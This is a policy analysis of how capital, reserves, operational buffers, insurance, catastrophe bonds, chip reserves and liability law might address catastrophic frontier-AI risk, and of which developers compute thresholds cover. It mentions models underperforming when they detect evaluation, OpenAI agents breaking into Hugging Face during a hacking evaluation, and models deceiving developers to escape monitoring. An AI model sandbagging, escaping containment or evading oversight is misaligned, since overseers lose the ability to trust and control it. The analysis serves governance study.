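Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Its victims then go without full compensation. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that the firm also has too little reason to prevent the harm, because it can lose no more than it has.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets and no debts has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save the owners only $0.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not take it, even if the courts worked perfectly.

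Damage on this scale has happened before, though not through AI. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

The calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because developers also have reputations to protect and their staff would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. But other pressures make the problem worse. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a developer bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefits, and that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

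### What each instrument does

Proposals use "capital", "reserve" and "buffer" for different measures. Some provide money after an accident, while others can only make an accident less likely.

| Instrument | Before harm | After harm | Status for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital | Gives the owners more to lose | Absorbs losses | Proposal |
| Cash reserve | Keeps money from being spent on other things | Pays claims quickly, up to the amount held | Proposal |
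| Liability insurance | Premiums and conditions can reward care | Insurer pays up to the policy limit | Some voluntary cover; a mandate is a proposal |
| Compute or staff time for safety | Supports testing and research | Pays nobody, but may help find the cause | Voluntary spending; a required minimum is a proposal |
| Government stock of chips | Can slow developers' access to new chips | Pays nobody | Some public stocks, intended to widen access |

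A bank's capital requirement protects its lenders, a purpose that does not fit AI well. The developer in the example has no debts, so its owners already provide all its funding, but it is still judgment-proof because the damage falls on outsiders. A useful capital rule for AI would have to base the required amount on possible harm. If the owners put in another $100 billion and left it there, they would have $200 billion to lose, and the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to them, twice as much as before but still less than it costs.

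A cash reserve may leave the owners' incentive unchanged. If the developer moves $14 billion of its existing $100 billion into a locked account, the owners can still lose $100 billion. The reserve still helps victims, because a company that spends heavily on chips might otherwise have little cash left when they sue.

Developers could also be required to hold reserves of compute or staff time rather than money. A developer with 100,000 chips, for example, might have to keep 10,000 of them for safety work. A regulator could count the chips fairly easily, but it would be harder to decide which work qualifies as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

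### A reserve based on revenue

A 2026 proposal would set a developer's cash reserve as a percentage of its token revenue, which is what it earns by charging for the text its models process and produce. The percentage would rise as models became more capable and harder to check. The lowest percentage is for specialised models whose outputs are mostly formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet a specification. The table applies the illustrative percentages to a developer with $40 billion in token revenue.

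| Type of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80% of outputs verified | 1–3% | $0.4–1.2 billion |
| General frontier model that has passed audits and outside testing | 5–10% | $2–4 billion |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $8–14 billion or more |

A developer that moved from the highest tier to the middle one would free between $4 billion and $12 billion in reserves. If investors expect a return of 12% a year and the reserve earns 4% in safe bonds, every $1 billion in reserve costs the owners $80 million a year. The move would then save them between $320 million and $960 million a year, or roughly 1–2% of revenue. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it might not persuade a company to delay a model it expected to put it ahead of its rivals.

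Unlike insurance, the reserve does not depend on anyone being willing to sell cover. It also takes effect earlier than a fine. Companies have little reason to save for fines they may never pay, since idle money lowers shareholders' returns. Under a reserve rule, investors would see the cost in advance and might value a developer less if its models were hard to verify.

Revenue is a poor measure of possible harm, though. A company that uses its most powerful model only for its own research, or gives it away, earns no token revenue from it and so would hold no reserve for it. The reserve would also cover little of the damage in the worst cases. The largest figure in the table, $14 billion, would cover the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, but it is less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of the pandemic to the United States.

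### Mehta's safety buffers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a second design, for models used only inside the company. "Macro-prudential" is a term from finance for rules that address risk across a whole sector as well as in single firms. Mehta borrows much of the vocabulary of bank regulation, but his buffers are operational controls rather than money, such as cutting a model off from networks, restricting the tools it can use, slowing its deployment and requiring independent tests.

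The main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as independently as any system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model. For a hypothetical model with training compute of 10^27 FLOP, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, the result is

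10^27 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10^26.

If the developer disconnects the model from most other systems, so that its reach falls to 0.05, the score falls tenfold to 4 × 10^25 without any change to the model. This gives the developer a quick way to reduce both the danger and the controls. But reach can grow again just as quickly, so Mehta would recalculate the score after every change in reach. He would also set a minimum reach for very capable models, since a fully isolated one would otherwise score zero.

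Because every model is compared with the industry's most advanced systems, a competitor's advance can lower a model's score. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the model in the example would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 for autonomy, and its total score would halve. The model would be as dangerous as before, but controls on it could loosen during a race between developers. Mehta considers adjusting scores this way suitable for a sector-wide rule.

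Two other measures adjust the buffers. One counts hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have full access. The other, the Alignment Robustness Score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's example, about 400 researchers at a large developer use a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a score of about 3.2 × 10^25. Because the developer has revealed only part of what the model can access, the regulator instead uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the model falls into it because of the developer's partial disclosure.

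Testers have spent 1,680 hours on this model, but 1,200 of those hours came from the developer's own staff and count at only 30%. The weighted total is 588, below the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. The model also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. As a result, it loses the ability to change the software pipeline that feeds the company's products until an independent audit is complete. It can send data only to approved systems, and the developer may not give it new users or tools. Mehta calls all these thresholds illustrative.

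He would also create a tier for "systemically important" developers, as bank regulators do for the largest banks. A developer would qualify if its failure or a breach of its systems could seriously affect the rest of the industry. The buffers would depend on the scores of individual models and on the developer's overall scale, including its computing power and the number of businesses that rely on it.

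Another part of the plan is based on the counter-cyclical buffer, which makes banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta's version would track the growth rate of the systemically important developers' combined Compute-at-Risk, along with the results of benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities. If combined Compute-at-Risk rose from 2 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 in one quarter, the government body in charge would have to announce whether it would tighten controls and explain its decision. It could relax them when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

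Developers who expected tighter controls might rush to finish their work first, or hide it. To discourage this, Mehta would base the adjustment on a running average over weeks or a few quarters. A model that crossed a preset danger threshold could still face new controls at once. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the US agencies he suggests for running it can legally compel reports.

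### A government reserve of chips

A government could also slow progress during a surge by controlling the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve" in which one or more governments would buy most or all leading AI chips at market price, then sell them or rent them out at a pace they chose. The reserve might, for example, fill half of every order and hold back the other half for at least six months. A developer that ordered 100,000 chips would get 50,000 and, if it had no others, would need twice as long for a training run.

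A production quota would also limit supply, but it would reduce chipmakers' sales and discourage them from building factories. Under the reserve, chipmakers could still sell everything they made, and the government could release more chips whenever it wanted. Until then, it could rent them out for graphics or low-risk AI work.

A government buying most new AI chips would probably need hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The five largest owners of AI chips spent $230 billion on capital investment in one quarter of 2026, although that includes buildings and other equipment. The government could recover much of its spending by selling the chips, but any it kept would lose value as newer ones appeared. Its purchases could also push up prices. Sastry and colleagues worry most about giving officials power over the pace of an entire technology.

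This kind of reserve is an asset-level control and has little in common with a bank's reserve. It would not provide money for victims, affect existing chips or stop developers from finding more efficient methods.

The public stocks of computing power planned or proposed so far have a different purpose, and none of the three described here would hold chips back from developers. Fortune (2025) reported in February that South Korea would secure 10,000 high-performance processors within the year to keep up with other countries. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) noted that the bill that became California's SB 53 included a public AI compute reserve called CalCompute. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for "strategic compute" and compared it to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. It would guarantee the government enough chips to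 run frontier models for national security.

### No agreed risk weight

Both the revenue reserve and Mehta's buffers depend on measuring misalignment, the gap between what a model does and what its developer or users intend. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to the records of many earlier borrowers that banks can use to estimate losses on home loans. Even with those records, banks have understated their risk weights.

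In Mehta's example, the lowest plausible values for autonomy and reach give a score of 1.65 × 10^25, and the highest give nearly four times as much. The formula itself is also a guess. Doubling a model's training compute raises the score as much as doubling its reach, but no evidence shows that the two are equally dangerous.

Better tests would help only up to a point. Mehta cites research in which frontier models underperformed when they recognised that they were being evaluated. A high robustness score might therefore show only that a model behaves well when it detects a test. The revenue reserve's reliance on formal proof has a similar weakness, because a proof can cover only what someone has specified, and nobody has fully specified good behaviour for a general-purpose model.

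Developers would also have a reason to choose figures that favor them. To counter this, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's own score and the standard one, and outside audits. These would make the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. He acknowledges that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance by seeming more precise than the measurements justify.

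Operational controls have a considerable advantage over financial ones because regulators can set them using rough scores. Most people would agree that a model connected to thousands of companies needs stricter controls than the same model on an isolated machine, and a regulator can act on that ranking without knowing the probability of disaster. But a cash reserve requires a specific amount, and the available evidence doesn't show whether the right amount for an unverifiable model is 2%, 20% or 200% of revenue.

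### Mandatory liability insurance

Insurance would leave estimating the risk to insurers, which lose money if they get it wrong. Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against harm to others, as nearly every US state requires of car owners. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess developers' safety, set premiums and make cover conditional on improvements.

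Weil prefers insurers to private auditors chosen by the developers, because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, so an ordinary model update would not require a new policy. A new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights would lead the insurer to reassess the risk.

Where evidence is thin, the insurer could charge more. Weil sees this as a tax on opacity, which a developer could reduce by making its systems easier to examine. In response to the problem of risk weights, he argues that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. They insured satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. Trout adds that nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, when the latest government report estimated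 one in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right.

Insurance can correct a developer's incentives only up to the policy limit. If the developer in the first example had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, and the premium exactly reflected the risk, the precaution would save it about $0.6 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion. The developer would need several hundred billion dollars of cover before the $2 billion precaution paid for itself.

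No such cover is available. According to Trout, insurers have been unwilling to sell OpenAI and Anthropic enough insurance even for multibillion-dollar lawsuits over much smaller harms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers advertise cover for false statements by chatbots or for models whose performance declines, while others exclude AI from their policies. The paper records what insurers claim in public, which may differ from what they would pay.

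The most difficult risk in their survey is the failure of a model on which many businesses depend. Insurers normally rely on claims being independent. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim, can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million. If one faulty model led to a claim on every policy at once, the bill would be $10 billion. This is a realistic concern because three companies' models account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

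An insurance mandate could make little difference if it let developers use captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. Google and Microsoft already insure some risks this way. A captive brings in no outside money and is hardly an independent judge of its parent's safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with captives of this kind. His preferred mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and would encourage a few major developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own.

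### The record of insurers

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and premiums prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout expects insurance to work best where the company had poor incentives before it was insured, as a judgment-proof developer does.

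His strongest example is nuclear power in the United States, where insurers inspect plants, model accidents and rate safety, and serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%. He also cites workers' compensation. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags during a century in which deaths per mile fell by 90%.

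These examples show that insurers can contribute to safety, but the figures don't isolate the effect of insurance. Nuclear plants also had a government regulator with inspectors on site, and factories and cars improved for many reasons, including better machinery, roads and laws. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although he says he did the research before joining and without its money.

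Cyber insurance has a worse record. After an attack, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This may save the insurer money, but the company learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout reports that Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurers to price AI risks in ways that do little to encourage safety. In other markets, insurers have underpriced risks to attract customers or asked for paperwork instead of real precautions.

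Cyber insurers have improved recently, and many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. They also agree on some basic protections that customers must have. Frontier AI resembles cyber risk in how fast it changes, but it resembles nuclear power in the scale of a possible disaster. A specialised insurer with a few large customers would have the time and motive to examine them closely, whereas several insurers competing for the same customers might be tempted to cut prices and ask fewer questions.

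### Insurance without liability

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible. If victims can rarely prove that an AI developer was negligent, claims will be rare and premiums low, no matter how dangerous the models are. Friedman concedes that his proposal for shared liability would have little effect in that case.

The remedy would be to change liability law. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would hold frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove fault. It would apply to companies that have done a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, and to harms such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill would exempt businesses that only used the model, directing claims towards the developer.

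The model bill does not require developers to hold capital, reserves or insurance, so on its own it would establish who is liable without ensuring that they can pay. An insurance mandate would ensure that money is available, but if liability is weak, developers may not owe it. The two measures would work much better together. Strict liability would also reduce what insurers gain when lawyers conceal evidence of negligence.

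### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If an AI catastrophe met the bond's definition, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

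The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. Even the larger figure is a twentieth of the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, which would still be small compared with the cost of a major disaster.

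Developers that scored better on an index of safety practices would pay a lower coupon, but the index would face the same measurement problems as any other risk weight. Defining the catastrophe that triggers payment is also difficult. If payment depends on a court judgment, victims could wait for years. Payment could instead follow automatically from a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, but the event might not match the actual harm. A third option is to pay when industry-wide losses pass a set level, which would avoid arguments about blame but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

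AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers for the catastrophe bonds would suggest the danger was greater than developers admitted. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the product. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more than investors about the risk, so someone would have to assess it carefully before the bonds could be sold at a sensible price. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, partly because investors must provide all the money in advance.

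### Industry pools and government cover

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage, the government would be responsible for about $6.5 billion.

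*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three similar layers for frontier AI: mandatory private insurance, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for extreme events. The AI pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, whereas the nuclear industry's equivalent layer covers large accidents. Sharing routine losses would do little about catastrophic risk and could make individual developers less careful about everyday failures.

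The drawback of government cover is that taxpayers pay for the worst accidents. With layers the size of Price-Anderson's, the government would bear almost 99% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would have to help after such a disaster anyway, so it should agree terms beforehand and ask for premiums and safety requirements in return. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest amount of money. The US terrorism insurance programme charges less for its support, and they cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. An AI scheme could have either result, depending on what Congress demanded.

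Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until its money ran out, and the other frontier developers would then pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose the developer from the first example is one of five, each with $100 billion. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would lose everything and the other four would lose up to $400 billion in total. The $2 billion precaution is still worth only $0.5 billion a year to the developer, but is now worth $2 billion to the other four. If they paid $1.6 billion of the cost and the developer paid $0.4 billion, all five would be better off.

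Shared liability works mainly through pressure from competitors, who have the expertise to recognise carelessness. They would need access to one another's safety practices, and probably an exemption from competition law. They might also set up a mutual insurer that offered better cover to members that met higher standards.

In this example the scheme would bankrupt the whole frontier industry and still leave half the damage unpaid. In practice it could recover even less, because a catastrophe bad enough to ruin one developer would probably lead investors to sell shares in all of them. The other four might then be worth less than $100 billion each when they had to pay.

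### Harm that money cannot repair

The financial instruments are all least useful against human extinction, the harm that many people in AI safety fear most. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to award or collect damages. A larger reserve would make no difference afterwards, and it would give a company no further financial reason to prevent a disaster that would also destroy the company.

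Weil accepts that private money cannot cover such risks, and relies instead on two indirect effects. One is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved weakened safeguards and poor containment, which could also contribute to much worse events. An insurer that required better containment to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the extreme risk.

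Courts could also punish near misses. If a type of catastrophe normally follows about 100 near misses, a court could charge a developer $10 billion for each one, which a large company could pay. The expected penalty would be the same as that of a $1 trillion judgment, which the company could never pay. But the court would need to know how close each near miss came to catastrophe, which is the same problem as setting risk weights. Legal scholars also disagree about punitive damages, and some think limiting them would make AI easier to insure.

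These effects are worth having, but they do not help prevent a disaster that comes without smaller failures first, or one that can be prevented only by precautions that don't affect ordinary claims. Only rules that stop or restrict the dangerous activity can help in those cases. Mehta's controls are of that type, as are some of the powers in the plan for continuous supervision.

### Large and small developers

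Financial requirements may also strengthen the largest companies. Google could fund a reserve of 20% of revenue from its advertising profits, while a start-up that already spends more than it earns would have to raise the money from investors. Proving that a model is safe also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

Insurance could widen the gap between large and small developers. If insurers withdrew from catastrophic AI risks, Trout expects the largest developers to rely on captives (insurers they own) and smaller ones to pay very high premiums or go without cover. A mutual insurer open to every frontier developer would reduce the large developers' advantage, provided they did not set its terms to suit themselves.

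Small companies can be as dangerous as large ones, and they are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards against them. A developer with $1 billion in assets and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon has less to lose than one with $100 billion. Mehta would exempt small projects from most requirements and offer grants to academic and non-profit developers. These policies make sense only if those developers' models are also less risky.

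Weil argues that if a company cannot afford the premium for what it is doing, the system is working. That is right when the premium reflects the danger. But insurers might also charge a new company more because they know little about it, and it would then lose business to a larger competitor that was no safer.

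## Who each kind of rule covers

A capital or insurance requirement would apply only to companies that the law already defines as frontier developers. Very few companies meet that definition, and some of them own almost no chips. Chip controls cover far more parties: the exporter, any reseller, the data centre and every later holder of the chips, most of whom never train a large model. Workload rules fall in between, because they apply to compute providers and their largest customers.

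### How many there are

The US government lost its best source for a count of large clusters when President Trump revoked the order that made owners report them. The ownership figures still give a rough upper limit on how many organisations own one. At most about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and organisations other than the five largest owners held about 29% of them, or 4.6 million. If those organisations had gathered all their chips into clusters of 100,000, there would have been 46 clusters, so at most about 50 organisations, including the five largest, could have owned one. The true number must be much lower, because many chips sit in smaller groups. For clusters of 750 H100s, the size at which BIS's November rule starts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 6,000 owners.

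Models are easier to count, at least when developers announce them. In a list that ends in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

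Many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI often inferred it from a model's test scores. In its tests on models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, so the model could have been above or below the American threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slowest scenario and 80 in its fastest. The projection leaves out models that developers never announce and counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The EU should eventually have an official figure, because the AI Act requires the European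 Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

There are far fewer developers than models, because the same few firms release several models each. Epoch AI's 2025 list averaged 2.75 models per developer, and at that rate 30 models would come from about 11 developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States in 2025. Brookings, a think tank, describes California's SB 53 as applying to "only a handful of actors". New York officials will have a more reliable count in 2027, when large frontier developers active in the state must register.

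### Eight hard cases

A rule can leave out somebody who could cause the harm it is meant to prevent (omission) or place duties on somebody who could not (over-inclusion). The table assumes that the purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI.

The chip control in the table combines two US rules, the revoked requirement to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second and the November 2026 licensing rule for chips abroad. The training threshold applies a duty to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer rule consists of the heavier duties in New York's RAISE Act. The text of that act is clear on more of these cases than the text of California's law.

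| Case | Chip control | Training threshold | Developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with no frontier model | Covers, with some benefit | Rightly leaves out | Rightly leaves out |
| Frontier developer that rents every chip | Misses, but covers its compute provider | Covers | Covers |
| Well-funded laboratory with no revenue | Covers if it owns a large cluster | Covers | Misses |
| Trading firm with a large cluster | Covers, mostly needlessly | Rightly leaves out | Rightly leaves out |
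| Scientific supercomputer | Covers, mostly needlessly | Rightly leaves out simulations | Exempts academic research at New York universities |
| Company that modifies an open-weight model | Misses the dangerous ones | Misses the dangerous ones | Misses the dangerous ones |
| Foreign developer renting chips in a third country | Covers if its parent is in China, misses most others | Covers if the law applies where it trains or sells | Covers if its revenue is large and its model operates in New York |
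| State programme | Covers foreign programmes that import US chips | Covers unless the law exempts governments | Misses |

The cloud company, the trading firm and the supercomputer's operator all have hardware that could train a frontier model, but they normally use it for something else. A reporting duty on the cloud company is still useful, because one of its customers may be a developer that regulators have never heard of. The trading firm uses its chips to predict share prices, so it has little to report beyond owning them, and requiring it to write a safety plan would be pointless. But it could start training a general-purpose model on the same chips next month, and its cluster report might be a regulator's only advance notice.

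The training threshold and the RAISE Act do not cover the trading firm because they apply to models with broad training data and a wide range of uses, and a model trained only on market prices has neither. They would apply if a frontier developer used its own general-purpose model to trade. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this as an example of a risk that could depend on the developer's staff, strategies and other systems as much as on the model.

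A climate simulation on a scientific supercomputer is not a training run, but biological research is harder to classify. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A research group with 1,000 of the chips in the example cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, but only three days to reach 10^23. Heim and Koessler doubt that a threshold suits specialised biological tools. These tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories would fall under the rule, and their capabilities depend much more on data quality than those of general-purpose models do.

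According to the New York State Senate's text, the RAISE Act exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. Without this exemption, a large university with a hospital could count as a large frontier developer, because its revenue may well exceed $500 million. A university in another state would get no exemption if its model operated in New York.

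### Developers with no chips or no revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. If the law required whoever possessed a cluster to report it, the duty would fall on companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which know where the chips are but know much less about how the models behave. A duty attached to the training run or the developer would apply to the developer whichever chips it used.

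The main omission in the American state laws is that their heavier duties don't cover a laboratory with no revenue. Suppose such a laboratory trains a model above the threshold in January 2027, starts selling access in March 2028 and earns $600 million by December. Both laws base these duties on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so they would begin on 1 January 2029, about two years after the training run.

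An earlier New York bill had a better test for this case. The New York State Senate's copy defines a large developer as one that has trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million in compute and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory would have met this definition after its second run. Loring (2026) explains in *New York's RAISE Act* that Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to drop this test when she signed the bill.

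### Modified, foreign and government models

The threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only the compute that the developer itself uses or intends to use, and the RAISE Act has the same wording. A company that modifies somebody else's open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, normally uses far less than this. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations and the modification takes 1% as much, the company uses 3 × 10^24, or 3% of the threshold. It could do this on 10,000 rented H100s in about nine days.

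Most of these companies adapt a model to a language or a line of business, so leaving them out is sensible. But a company could use the same method to remove a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and none of the rules in the table would cover it. Lowering the threshold enough to include this company would also bring in many harmless ones. A better test would be based on how the modification changed the model. Epoch AI reported that EU discussions were moving in this direction in 2025, with separate coverage only for modified models whose risk had changed significantly.

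When a foreign developer rents chips in a third country, the November rule depends mostly on the developer's nationality. A supplier that would need a licence to serve a company from Beijing could serve one from Tokyo without a licence, even if both planned the same training run. The RAISE Act depends on where the model is, and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. It would cover the Tokyo company if that company was large enough and offered its model to New Yorkers, but not if it used the model only in Japan.

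Government programmes fall outside the RAISE Act because it defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. A company that trains a model under a government contract is still covered, although neither state counts risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic risks. Export licences do cover foreign governments that want American chips, and their programmes probably worry US officials most.

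### Inference and internal use

A training threshold counts the operations used to train a model, but most harm would come from running it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold, and then runs it on the 100,000-chip cluster for a year. The cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, roughly 25 times as many as the training took, and none of them would count toward the threshold. The developer could use them to run thousands of copies of the model at once, or to let each copy work on a problem for much longer.

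Improvements after pretraining can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler therefore think regulators should choose a threshold based on finished products such as ChatGPT, and could lower it by a factor of about ten to allow for later improvements.

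A widely used model can also be dangerous without being exceptionally capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on. If attackers manipulated it, they could disrupt many parts of the economy at once. Heim and Koessler suggest identifying such models by combining training compute with the number of users. But that would miss a powerful model that a developer kept for its own staff.

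The state laws partly cover this internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins the training run, even if it never releases the model. But it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it "deploys" it, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. A large developer could therefore use an unreleased model for a year and publish nothing about it, though it would still have to send officials confidential risk summaries. The developer can change the quarterly schedule for these summaries on its own in California but needs the state's agreement in New York.

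### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), the agents broke into Hugging Face. The harm came from how OpenAI ran and contained the agents, which a rule on chip ownership would not have addressed. OpenAI held the chips lawfully, and regulators already knew who it was. Location checks and compute providers' identity checks would not have helped either, because the chips were where they were supposed to be and OpenAI was a known customer.

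A training threshold might have covered the models, but it would have helped only if its duties continued after training. California's developer rule comes closer, because it requires large developers to follow a safety framework that addresses internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

Even so, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and most involve death, injury or catastrophe. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. These agents were in an evaluation designed to test hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether any deception by them would count.

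Rules for developers can miss a developer that regulators don't know about. Suppose a company collects 100,000 diverted H100s, about a third of the lowest estimate for smuggling into China through 2025, and secretly uses them to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. A list of known frontier developers would not include it. A statute might legally cover it, since the duties apply to anyone who meets the definition, but New York's register depends on companies coming forward.

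Investigators looking for an unknown developer that uses diverted chips should have more success starting with the chips. A reseller's records, a failed location check or an unexplained data centre could lead them to the developer. Export controls would already have failed to prevent the diversion, so much would depend on whether officials could still trace the chips after the sale.

### Why a lower threshold trades one error for the other

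Some harmless models use more training compute than some dangerous ones, so legislators cannot set a compute threshold that separates the two groups. A threshold low enough to include an efficient but dangerous model will also include harmless models that used more compute. Raising it to exclude those harmless models would exclude the dangerous one too.

Epoch AI's 2025 list shows how quickly coverage grows as the threshold falls. The table uses the 25 models for which the list gives a numerical estimate.

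| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Developers | Developers added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | Anthropic, xAI |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 | ByteDance, Mistral, Zhipu |
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia |

On these estimates, halving the threshold from 10^26 would have added three of the five leading developers, correcting a serious omission. Lowering it to 10^25 would have added seven more developers and 19 more models. Some of those models might have deserved closer scrutiny, but a regulator could not have known which ones in advance.

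A rule that covers too many models can also lead a regulator to miss dangerous ones. If the law covers 25 models and the regulator has enough staff to examine only 10 closely each year, the most dangerous model may be among the other 15. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point, that governments have few people with the technical knowledge to do this work.

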